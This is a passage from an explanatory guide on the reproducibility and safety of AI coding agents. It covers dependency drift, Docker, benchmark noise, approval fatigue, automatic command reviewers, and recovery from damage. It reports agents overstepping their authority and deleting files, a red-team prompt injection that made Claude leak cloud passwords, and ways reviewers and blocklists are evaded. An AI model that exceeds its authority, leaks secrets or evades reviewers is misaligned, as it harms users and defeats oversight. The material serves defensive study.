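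Even the versions that remain aren't a reliable record. The conversation is dated February 28, 2024, but matplotlib 3.9.2 came out that August, so someone must have changed the transcript later or run the code again.

Exact versions matter because libraries add, remove and change functions. In an example from *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), code written for version 4.36.2 of a library may call a function that is missing or behaves differently in version 4.8.0.

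People leave out this information too. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a study in which only 25% of the R files in a research archive ran at the first attempt, and another in which over 90% of published Jupyter notebooks didn't document their external dependencies.

### Leftovers from earlier runs

Variables left over in a Jupyter session can also change a result. Suppose one block loads share prices in cents. A second block divides them by 100 to get dollars and then draws a chart, but the chart command fails. The model corrects the command and runs the second block again, which divides the prices by 100 a second time. The chart shows a $150 share at $1.50, and Python reports no error. If someone later runs the saved code from the beginning, the chart shows $150.

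A container that stays open also keeps installed packages. Suppose an early script installs openpyxl, a library for reading Excel files, and a later script uses pandas to open a spreadsheet. Pandas needs openpyxl for this but doesn't install it automatically, so the later script works only because of the earlier installation. Its code doesn't refer to openpyxl, and it fails in a new container that has only pandas.

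Old files can mislead the user in a similar way. If stock_gains.png is still in the working folder from last week and today's script fails to save a new chart, the user may open the old one. AG2's example deletes its temporary folder after use so that the files don't affect later conversations.

### How often agents' projects run on a clean machine

For *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) gave the same 100 prompts to Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Every prompt asked for a complete list of dependencies and a project that would be fully reproducible in a clean environment. The researchers reset an Ubuntu machine before each test, installed only what the agent had listed, and ran the code unchanged.

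| Language | Projects | Ran without changes |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 120 | 107 (89.2%) |
| JavaScript | 105 | 65 (61.9%) |
| Java | 75 | 33 (44.0%) |
| All | 300 | 205 (68.3%) |

A missing dependency caused only 10 of the 95 failures, although the paper's subtitle refers to "dependency gaps". Complete dependency lists would have raised the success rate to 71.7% at most. Another 50 projects had bugs in the code, such as wrong file locations or variables without a value, and 16 were too malformed to process. Most of these would presumably have failed on any computer. The failures also include 14 projects that ran but needed an outside service, such as a database, to work fully.

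Vangala and colleagues also report that programs needed 13.5 times as many packages as the agents had listed. In one example, an agent listed scikit-learn, pandas and matplotlib, but the program loaded 52 packages. This gap is largely normal, because pip installs indirect dependencies automatically. The researchers traced the loaded packages only for Python projects that had already run without help.

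The figure of 13.5 is also doubtful. It is the simple average of three growth factors in the paper, 12.3 for Python, 9.7 for JavaScript and 18.4 for Java, but elsewhere the paper gives 2.5, 1.0 and 9.5.

Indirect dependencies matter more when someone runs the project again a year later. If an agent pins the versions of only three of 52 packages, the versions of the other 49 can still change.

### The follow-up study of October 2026

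Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, had three agents each write 50 programs in each of four languages, 600 in all. Each program ran in a new Docker container with little more than the language's own tools. If it failed, the researchers gave the agent the error message and allowed up to ten rounds of repairs. Claude Code also did every task twice more from scratch, which brought the total to 1,000 runs.

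| Agent | Python, first attempt | JavaScript, first attempt | Java, first attempt | C++, first attempt | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 86% | 96% | 18% | 36% | 100% in all four languages |
| Codex | 88% | 88% | Between 44% and 88% | 44% | 94% in C++, 100% in the others |
| Gemini Code Assist | 32% | 84% | Between 32% and 84% | 80% | 96% in Java, 98% in C++, 100% in the others |

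These results undermine the earlier study's advice to choose an agent by programming language. In 2025, all 40 of Gemini's Python projects ran, as did 80% of Claude Code's Java projects. In the new test, only 32% of Gemini's Python projects and 18% of Claude Code's Java projects ran at the first attempt. The tasks, prompts and models had all changed, so first-attempt rates from one test don't reliably predict those in another.

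The new prompt may have caused some of the failures. It required an exact version of every direct and indirect dependency, and a model that writes such a list from memory can easily name versions that conflict. In Python, Java and C++, projects with longer lists failed more often at the first attempt, but this may be because harder tasks need more packages.

Most repairs took one to three rounds, and almost every project eventually ran. In C++, 28 of Claude Code's 32 initial failures occurred because the code relied on a system library that the clean container lacked, such as OpenSSL, which handles encryption. Many developers' computers have such libraries, so running the code there would have hidden the mistake. Claude Code corrected all 28 projects after it received the error.

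A program that runs can still come with a poor list of dependencies. Vangala and Malik compared the packages that each agent declared, the ones the installer added and the ones the program loaded. In Python, installed packages outnumbered declared ones by about 2 to 1 on average, far below the ratio of 12.3 to 1 in the earlier paper. Part of the difference is probably because Vangala and Malik prompted the agents to include indirect dependencies. In JavaScript, the ratio was 11.4 to 1. The JavaScript programs never loaded about 49% of the declared packages, and about 62% of the packages they did load were missing from the agents' original lists.

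These percentages may overstate the waste, because the researchers traced only one run of each program and a different input might have used some of the unused packages. The C++ figures are unreliable because tracing can't detect libraries compiled into the program.

### Saving a run so that someone else can repeat it

For the stock chart, a repeatable run takes five steps:

1. **Save the input.** Download the prices once and store them in a file with the date of the download.
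2. **Record exact versions.** Install the libraries in a new environment, check that the script works, and have pip write a lock file, a list of every direct and indirect dependency with its exact version. The command "pip freeze" produces such a list. In a container that has been open for days, the list would include leftovers.
3. **Build an image and record its digest.** A tag such as python:3.12-slim is a label that its publisher can move to a newer image. A digest is a long code calculated from the image's contents, so it always refers to the same image.
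4. **Run the script in an empty container.** Give it a new folder that holds only the script and the price file.
5. **Keep the records.** Save the script, data, lock file, image, output and exit code. Also save the conversation and the agent's settings, including the exact version of the model.

The build instructions for a Docker image go in a file called a Dockerfile. A short one for this task could read:

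```
FROM python:3.12-slim@sha256:<digest of the base image>
COPY requirements.lock .
RUN pip install --no-deps -r requirements.lock
```

With --no-deps, pip installs only the packages in the lock file. If the lock file leaves out a package that the script uses, the final run fails and shows that it is missing. Without this option, pip would install the missing package in whatever version it selected that day.

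After uploading the image to a registry, the user can run it by its digest:

```
docker run --rm --network none \
  -v "$PWD/clean-job:/workspace" -w /workspace \
  <registry>/stock-charts@sha256:<digest> \
  python stock_gains.py
```

The container starts without anything left over from earlier runs and has no network access, so the script can't download newer prices. Docker deletes the container afterwards, but the chart stays in the clean-job folder.

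An agent can do most of this work itself. *ICAE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole projects, requires them to put every installation step in a saved script because the tests run in a fresh container. Before they finish, they must also delete the results of earlier builds and then pass the public tests.

### Why the Dockerfile alone isn't enough

A Dockerfile lists the steps for building an image, but repeating those steps later can produce a different image. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) repeated 5,298 builds that had succeeded on GitHub less than two years earlier, in 2023. Only 72% still worked. They could compare the packages in 1,096 of the new images with the originals, and found identical versions in 70. In half of the rebuilt images, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version.

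Better-written Dockerfiles help somewhat. Of 121 Dockerfiles for Docker's official images, 88% still worked. Across the main sample, the usual advice on writing Dockerfiles explained little of the difference between images that changed and those that stayed the same. Dockerfiles that specified exact software versions were rebuilt successfully more often.

Storing the finished image avoids the rebuild, but someone has to keep it. Of the 3,620 original images whose locations Malka and colleagues knew, 2,079 were no longer accessible. A digest identifies an image but can't restore a deleted one, so an important result needs its own saved copy of the image.

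Some projects have the stricter aim of rebuilding an image bit for bit, so that anyone can check that a published image comes from its published source. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, examined 2,000 GitHub projects and could build images for 1,123. Two builds in a row gave identical images for only 2.7% of these. Standardizing timestamps raised the share to about 21%. Logs, caches and loose version numbers were among the causes of the remaining differences.

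A data analysis rarely needs this, since a different timestamp in a log doesn't change a chart. Solarin's template also deletes Python's saved bytecode, which can slow the program down.

A build next year may differ even if two builds on the same day are identical. Solarin's short example of a reproducible Dockerfile fixes the version of Flask, a library for websites, but not the versions of Flask's own dependencies. A full lock file would fix those too.

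Keeping software at fixed versions preserves its old security flaws along with its old behavior. A reasonable compromise is to keep the stored image unchanged for checking past results and build a new one for current work. The user can then run the script in both and compare the charts.

### What can still change the result

**Live data** changes between runs of the same code. A script that downloads and plots this year's prices up to today will draw a longer line tomorrow. Data services also correct old figures, so a request for the same dates may return different numbers. Running the script on the saved price file avoids both problems.

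**Processors** differ too. An image contains programs compiled for a particular type of processor, and recent Macs use a different type from most servers. Publishers often offer a separate image for each type under one tag, so two computers using the same tag can run different files. Results may then differ in the last decimal places because the libraries round differently or add numbers in a different order. A check should allow for tiny differences, such as one part in a billion, but its tolerance should be small enough to catch real errors.

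A script that finishes on one computer can exceed the time limit on a slower one. For example, a script that takes eight seconds on a fast laptop stays within AG2's ten-second limit. On a computer half as fast, it would need 16 seconds, so the executor would stop it before it finished.

Memory limits can make a script that works on one computer fail on another. A script that briefly needs 700 megabytes will run on most laptops but not in a container limited to 512 megabytes. Linux usually kills the process before Python can print a traceback, so the model may look for a bug in code that is correct.

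### Would the agent write the same code again?

Copying the environment exactly doesn't guarantee that the model will produce the same code again. In the October 2026 study, Claude Code attempted each task three times in each language and never declared the same set of packages in all three attempts. In Python, the three lists for a task included an average of 5.5 different packages in total, of which only 0.2 appeared on all three lists. All the programs that Vangala and Malik compared eventually ran, so different packages don't necessarily lead to different results. But someone who has checked one version's dependencies can't assume that the next version will have the same ones.

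Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much success rates vary between repeated runs. They ran twelve combinations of model, harness and settings ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the combination, the success rates of the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Identical runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and a small early difference could lead to a different way of solving the problem.

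One of the weaker combinations solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

Many model services have a setting called temperature, which controls how random each choice of token is. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely token and so produce the same output each time. The output still varied in these tests, because rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can change which token ranks first. Temperature zero can also make a model perform worse, and one model's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

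These were open models, and the best of them solved about 64% of the tasks. Some newer agents have steadier overall scores. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of changes to web applications, Claude Fable 5's grades had a standard deviation of 0.004 over three runs, compared with about 0.025 for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. *SWE-NFI* (2026) ran agents five times on tasks such as making software faster, and Claude Code's average improvement was 13.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Results on individual tasks can still change when the total is steady, because a new failure on one task can cancel out a new success on another.

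A user who wants the same chart again should therefore run the saved script instead of repeating the request. The user may not be able to repeat the request later. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that most coding agents depend on closed models on remote servers, and that it can be hard to tell afterwards which model an agent used.

### How container limits change benchmark scores

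This matters when comparing agents, because two agents with different amounts of memory aren't taking the same test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, measured the effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The company had noticed its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Its system stopped any container that briefly exceeded the recommended resources, while the leaderboard's was more lenient.

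Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, with the same harness and tasks, under six resource settings. The strictest limited each container to the recommended resources, and the loosest set no limit. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed because of the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the agents that had crashed weren't on the way to a correct answer anyway.

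Above that level, infrastructure failures fell by another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4 because the agent could solve tasks that it couldn't solve before. For example, one task requires a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing large libraries such as pandas and scikit-learn, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics with Python's standard library and need far less memory, so the limit affects which approach succeeds.

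The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic also had the impression that scores changed with the time of day, perhaps because the model's servers were busier at some hours, but did not measure this.

Anthropic advises skepticism about benchmark leads below 3 points unless the agents had the same documented setup. It recommends guaranteeing each container a set amount of memory and setting a higher limit at which the container stops. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the guaranteed amount prevented most crashes without clearly making the test easier.

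Even with equal resources, results vary randomly between runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that a real improvement of 2 points takes about 9 runs to detect, and one of 1 point takes about 36.

Tests can also change over time, as outside libraries and websites do. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including instructions that were too narrow and checks that were too loose. Their corrections raised agents' scores by up to 12 points, although the ranking of the 19 agents stayed nearly the same. Scores from the old and new versions therefore can't be compared, even for the same agent.

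Terminal-Bench 4.0 addresses both problems. Its developers used Anthropic's method to set the processor, memory and time limits, and now allow eight hours for every task. Users can also tell from the version number what to do after an update. If the first part changes, they have to run the agents again. If the second part changes, they only have to regrade the old runs, and if the third part changes, the old scores remain valid.

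## Approving commands, checking code and undoing damage

Even in a sandbox, an agent can damage the files it is allowed to change and leak data over any open connection. To reduce these risks, a person can approve a command before it runs, or a program or second model can check it. The user can also reverse the command's changes afterwards.

### Asking a person every time

A person may know things the model doesn't, such as that a folder called "old" holds the only copy of a thesis. Claude Code originally relied on this knowledge. It could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says this was practical only because most users were developers, who could judge a shell command. AutoGen's ALWAYS setting also lets a person intervene before any code runs.

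People stop reading the commands they are asked to approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. They may also have rejected plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

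Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, at one point in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it had let through. The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own files, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its reviewer works, but the gap between the testers and the reviewer is very large.

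*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 107 developers answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and another 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

### Asking only about certain actions

A sandbox can remove many of the permission requests. When Anthropic let Claude Code run commands freely inside one, requests fell by 84%. That figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining requests more carefully, but they have more time to do so.

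Sorting actions by what they can do can also reduce approval requests. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the home folder, because a change there could alter their permissions. They must also ask before submitting a computing job, even if the user has turned off requests for routine commands.

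The following defaults would suit most people who run an agent on their own computer:

| Action | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read or search project files | Allow | It changes nothing |
| Edit project files | Allow | Version control can restore them |
| Delete or overwrite files elsewhere | Ask | There may be no other copy |
| Install a new package | Ask | Its code may run during installation |
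| Change the agent's settings or leave the sandbox | Ask | The change could remove later safeguards |
| Send a message, spend money, publish something or change an online database | Ask | The user may be unable to reverse it |
| Send passwords or private files to an unknown site | Refuse | The user can't take them back |

Claude Code has a similar rule for the last row. Its automatic reviewer is designed never to approve sending private code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

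A useful request also states the consequences. "Delete 55,550 files in two projects" is easier to judge than the name of a script.

Asking the user first seems to help keep agents within their authority. *DelegationBench* (2026) describes a test based on 44 real cases in which agents had overstepped. Agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, depending on the setup, and those that asked first overstepped less often.

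But rules help only if they settle whether an action is allowed. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as deleting something or spending money.

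The group with rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided every time. The people with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an excessive action, they usually said yes. The experiment doesn't show why they approved more often than the other group. Nothing real was at stake, and developers might behave differently. Even so, "ask" is a weak rule for actions a person already knows the agent should never take.

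### A second agent as the checker

The original AutoGen paper tested whether a separate agent could do the checking. Wu and colleagues built a system that answered questions about a supply chain, such as what would happen if a coffee supplier could no longer ship to a particular roastery. It had three agents:

1. The Commander received the question and passed it to the Writer.
2. The Writer wrote code to calculate the answer.
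3. The Safeguard judged whether the code was safe.
4. If the Safeguard approved, the Commander ran the code and the Writer explained the result. Otherwise the Commander returned the problem to the Writer.

A test on 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe, compared this system with a single agent that both wrote and checked the code. The separate Safeguard raised the F1 score for identifying unsafe code by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5-turbo.

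F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged tasks that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe tasks that the checker flags. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a checker flags 45 of the 100 tasks, and 40 of those are unsafe. Its precision is 40/45, or 0.89. It has found 40 of the 50 unsafe tasks, so its recall is 0.80. Its F1 score is 0.84. A useless checker that flagged every task would have a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67.

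F1 is a poor guide to everyday performance. As *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) points out, it ignores the safe cases that a checker correctly accepts, and it changes with the share of bad cases. The checker in the example finds 80% of unsafe tasks and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If only 100 of 10,000 commands were unsafe, it would catch 80 of them and raise 990 false alarms. Its F1 score would fall to 0.14, although the checker hadn't changed. F1 also gives a missed deletion the same weight as a false alarm, even though a false alarm does the user far less harm.

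The AutoGen result is encouraging but limited. It covers so few tasks that chance could explain part of the smaller gain. The larger gain suggests that the weaker model had trouble doing both jobs at once, and current models may have less trouble.

### What newer reviewers achieve

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission requests with an automatic reviewer. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the default mode on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the review process. Reading files and editing the project need no review. For most other actions, a model quickly decides whether to allow or block the action, and it leans toward blocking. If it blocks the action, it reconsiders with more reasoning. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent must ask a person.

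The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't talk the reviewer into approving a command, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly.

In Anthropic's first tests, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misread the user as having consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

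Outside testers found a much higher miss rate, up to 81% according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), which also reports that 36.8% of actions never reached the reviewer. That test apparently used deliberately ambiguous requests, which make it hard for the reviewer to work out what the user allowed.

Anthropic later strengthened auto mode with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The reviewer's miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned a separate test of prompt injection, in which none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. The reviewer can account for only a little of this result, because attacks on the same models without it succeeded just 0.09% of the time. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with Codex's comparable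 Auto-review mode, down from 19.03% without review. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

### Judging what a command does

A reviewer that only reads commands can miss harm hidden in the programs they start. For example, the command "make clean" normally deletes files that a project can easily rebuild, but a file in the project determines what it deletes, which may include the source code.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different team from AutoGen's) describes Caper, a reviewer the team built for this problem. Caper saves the state of a container, runs the command there with the network off, and records which files the command reads and changes. A model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved state and gives the agent the reason for the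 rejection.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command destroyed a file. Each task had a safe version in which the same command did no harm.

| Reviewer | What it judges | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 71.6% | None |
| CARE | Mainly the command's text, using fixed rules | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | The user's messages and the agent's commands | 62.7% | 3.9% |
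| Caper | The command's observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The researchers designed these tasks to expose the weakness that Caper addresses. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so its score doesn't represent Anthropic's product. The gap was smaller on a more varied set of 682 tasks from another team, where harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks under auto mode and 6.7% under Caper.

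Caper adds a modest delay, taking a median of 3.2 seconds to approve or refuse a command, about the same as a version without information about the command's effects. But it observes only one run, so a malicious program could evade it by detecting the test environment or postponing the damage. Neither set of tasks included such attacks.

### Why a list of forbidden commands is incomplete

Many agents also compare commands with a list of dangerous ones. A rule that blocks rm would stop the first of these commands but not the others, although all three delete the same folder:

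```
rm -rf data
find data -delete
python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('data')"
```

The deletion could also be inside a script, in which case the command shows only the script's name. Wang and Zheng add that a hostile program can rename a forbidden tool or use its own code to do the same thing. They treat a command's name as a useful warning sign and rely on the kernel to enforce the limits.

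Longer lists don't solve this. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, counted 120 default rules in Codex's command filter, in about 4,700 lines of code. They also studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in 52 of them a filter had failed because it judged the command's text instead of its effect. Lists of permitted commands have the same weakness, since an agent allowed to run any Python program can do almost anything. Auto mode ignores such broad permissions, but Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

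### Ways to undo changes to files

How easily a user can undo an agent's mistake depends largely on what they saved beforehand. Among the harmful cases where Zhong and colleagues could determine the outcome, 31% were easy to recover from, usually with Git. Another 29% took considerable effort, such as restoring a backup, and 40% were at least partly permanent. People are more likely to report a permanent loss than one they fixed quickly, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower.

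| Method | What it can restore | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Version control, such as Git | Any version of a file that the user has committed | Uncommitted work, files that Git ignores, and anything outside the project |
| Backup the agent can't reach | All the files in the backup | Work done since the last backup |
| Snapshot | A disk, folder or container as it was at one moment | Later work, or anything if the snapshot itself is lost |
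| Copy-on-write folder | The files as they were before the run | Originals that the user has agreed to replace |

**Version control** is the most convenient way to undo damage to code. A user should commit all work before the agent starts, because an agent can discard uncommitted work with a command such as "git reset --hard". Auto mode's reviewer now receives the project's Git status before it evaluates such a command. The user should also send a copy to a remote server, because an agent can destroy the local history along with the files, as in the September loss.

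A backup must be somewhere the agent can't change it. A drive that stays plugged in may be as exposed as the original files, and a synchronized cloud folder may copy a deletion within seconds. Safer choices are a drive the user unplugs, or a service that keeps old versions and requires a password the agent doesn't have. The backup should go back more than a day, because in about 10% of the cases Zhong and colleagues could assess, the user noticed the damage only later.

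A snapshot is quick to make and restore, so a program can take one before every command, as Caper does. Snapshots are often stored on the same disk as the original files. They don't replace a backup, because they can be lost if the disk fails or if the agent has permission to delete them.

A **copy-on-write folder** looks to the program like the real folder. The program reads the original files, but when it changes one, the system saves the new version elsewhere and leaves the original alone. After the run, the user decides what to do with the changes. In Sandlock, "commit" applies them to the real folder, "abort" discards them, and "keep" stores them for inspection. A user without such software can get much the same effect by giving the agent a copy of the project and comparing the two folders afterward.

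Zhong and colleagues developed YoloFS, which combines a copy-on-write folder with a snapshot after each command. The agent receives a summary of each command's changes and can reverse them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the changes remained pending and the user could still reject them.

Agents did less well when the Caper team tested YoloFS on its own 102 dangerous tasks. They undid something in 66 runs, but 35.3% of the tasks still ended in harm. In normal use, a person could still catch the damage when reviewing the changes before accepting them. But reviewers may tire too, especially if they have to check hundreds of files.

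### What nobody can undo

None of these methods can recall an email, a payment or a public post. They can't restore records in an online database either, unless the service keeps its own backup. If a password leaks, restoring the old files doesn't make it secret again, so the user has to change it and check whether anyone has used it.

Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests until the user accepts the run, but Sandlock doesn't yet do this. Holding requests would also be difficult with programs that need a website's reply before they can continue. For now, the only reliable protection is to stop such actions before they happen.

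### Isolation first, or backups and ordinary care?

Anthropic puts its main effort into isolation, because any check that depends on a model or a person will sometimes fail. In an exercise in February 2026, one of its researchers sent an employee a harmless-looking request to run in Claude Code. The steps included a hidden instruction to send the employee's cloud passwords to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction seemed to come from the user, so a reviewer looking for departures from the user's wishes would have found none. Blocking access to the passwords or the network would have stopped the theft.

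People can reasonably object to isolation on a personal computer because it takes time to set up and can get in the way of the work. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox was too strict for legitimate tasks or too loose to prevent harm. Someone who has a good backup and uses an agent to tidy a few scripts may lose an afternoon's work at worst.

That argument holds if the agent reads only trusted files and can't reach any valuable passwords. Few personal computers meet the second condition, since most have a browser that is logged in to email and shops. Leaks made up 17% of the harmful cases in Zhong and colleagues' study, and a backup can't undo a leak. If "ordinary care" means reading every request, it is also a weak safeguard, because the paid testers refused few of the dangerous commands.

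Isolation should therefore come first for most people, even at home. A built-in sandbox is enough for many tasks and reduces interruptions, but a backup is still essential. Someone who has neither should start with the backup, which takes little time and also protects against disk failure.

### A short checklist

1. **To prevent leaks and damage outside the project:** use a sandbox that contains only the files the task needs. Leave passwords out and switch off the network, or limit it to named sites.
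2. **To prevent actions that nobody can undo:** withhold access to email, payments and live databases. If the task requires one of them, approve each use after checking the recipient, amount or records involved.
3. **To catch dangerous commands that a tired person would approve:** turn on an automatic reviewer, preferably one that examines the effects of a command.
4. **To avoid losing project files:** commit everything to Git and send a copy to a remote server before the run, or have the agent work on a copy.
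5. **To avoid losing everything else:** keep a backup that the agent can't reach, and restore a file from it now and then to check that it works.
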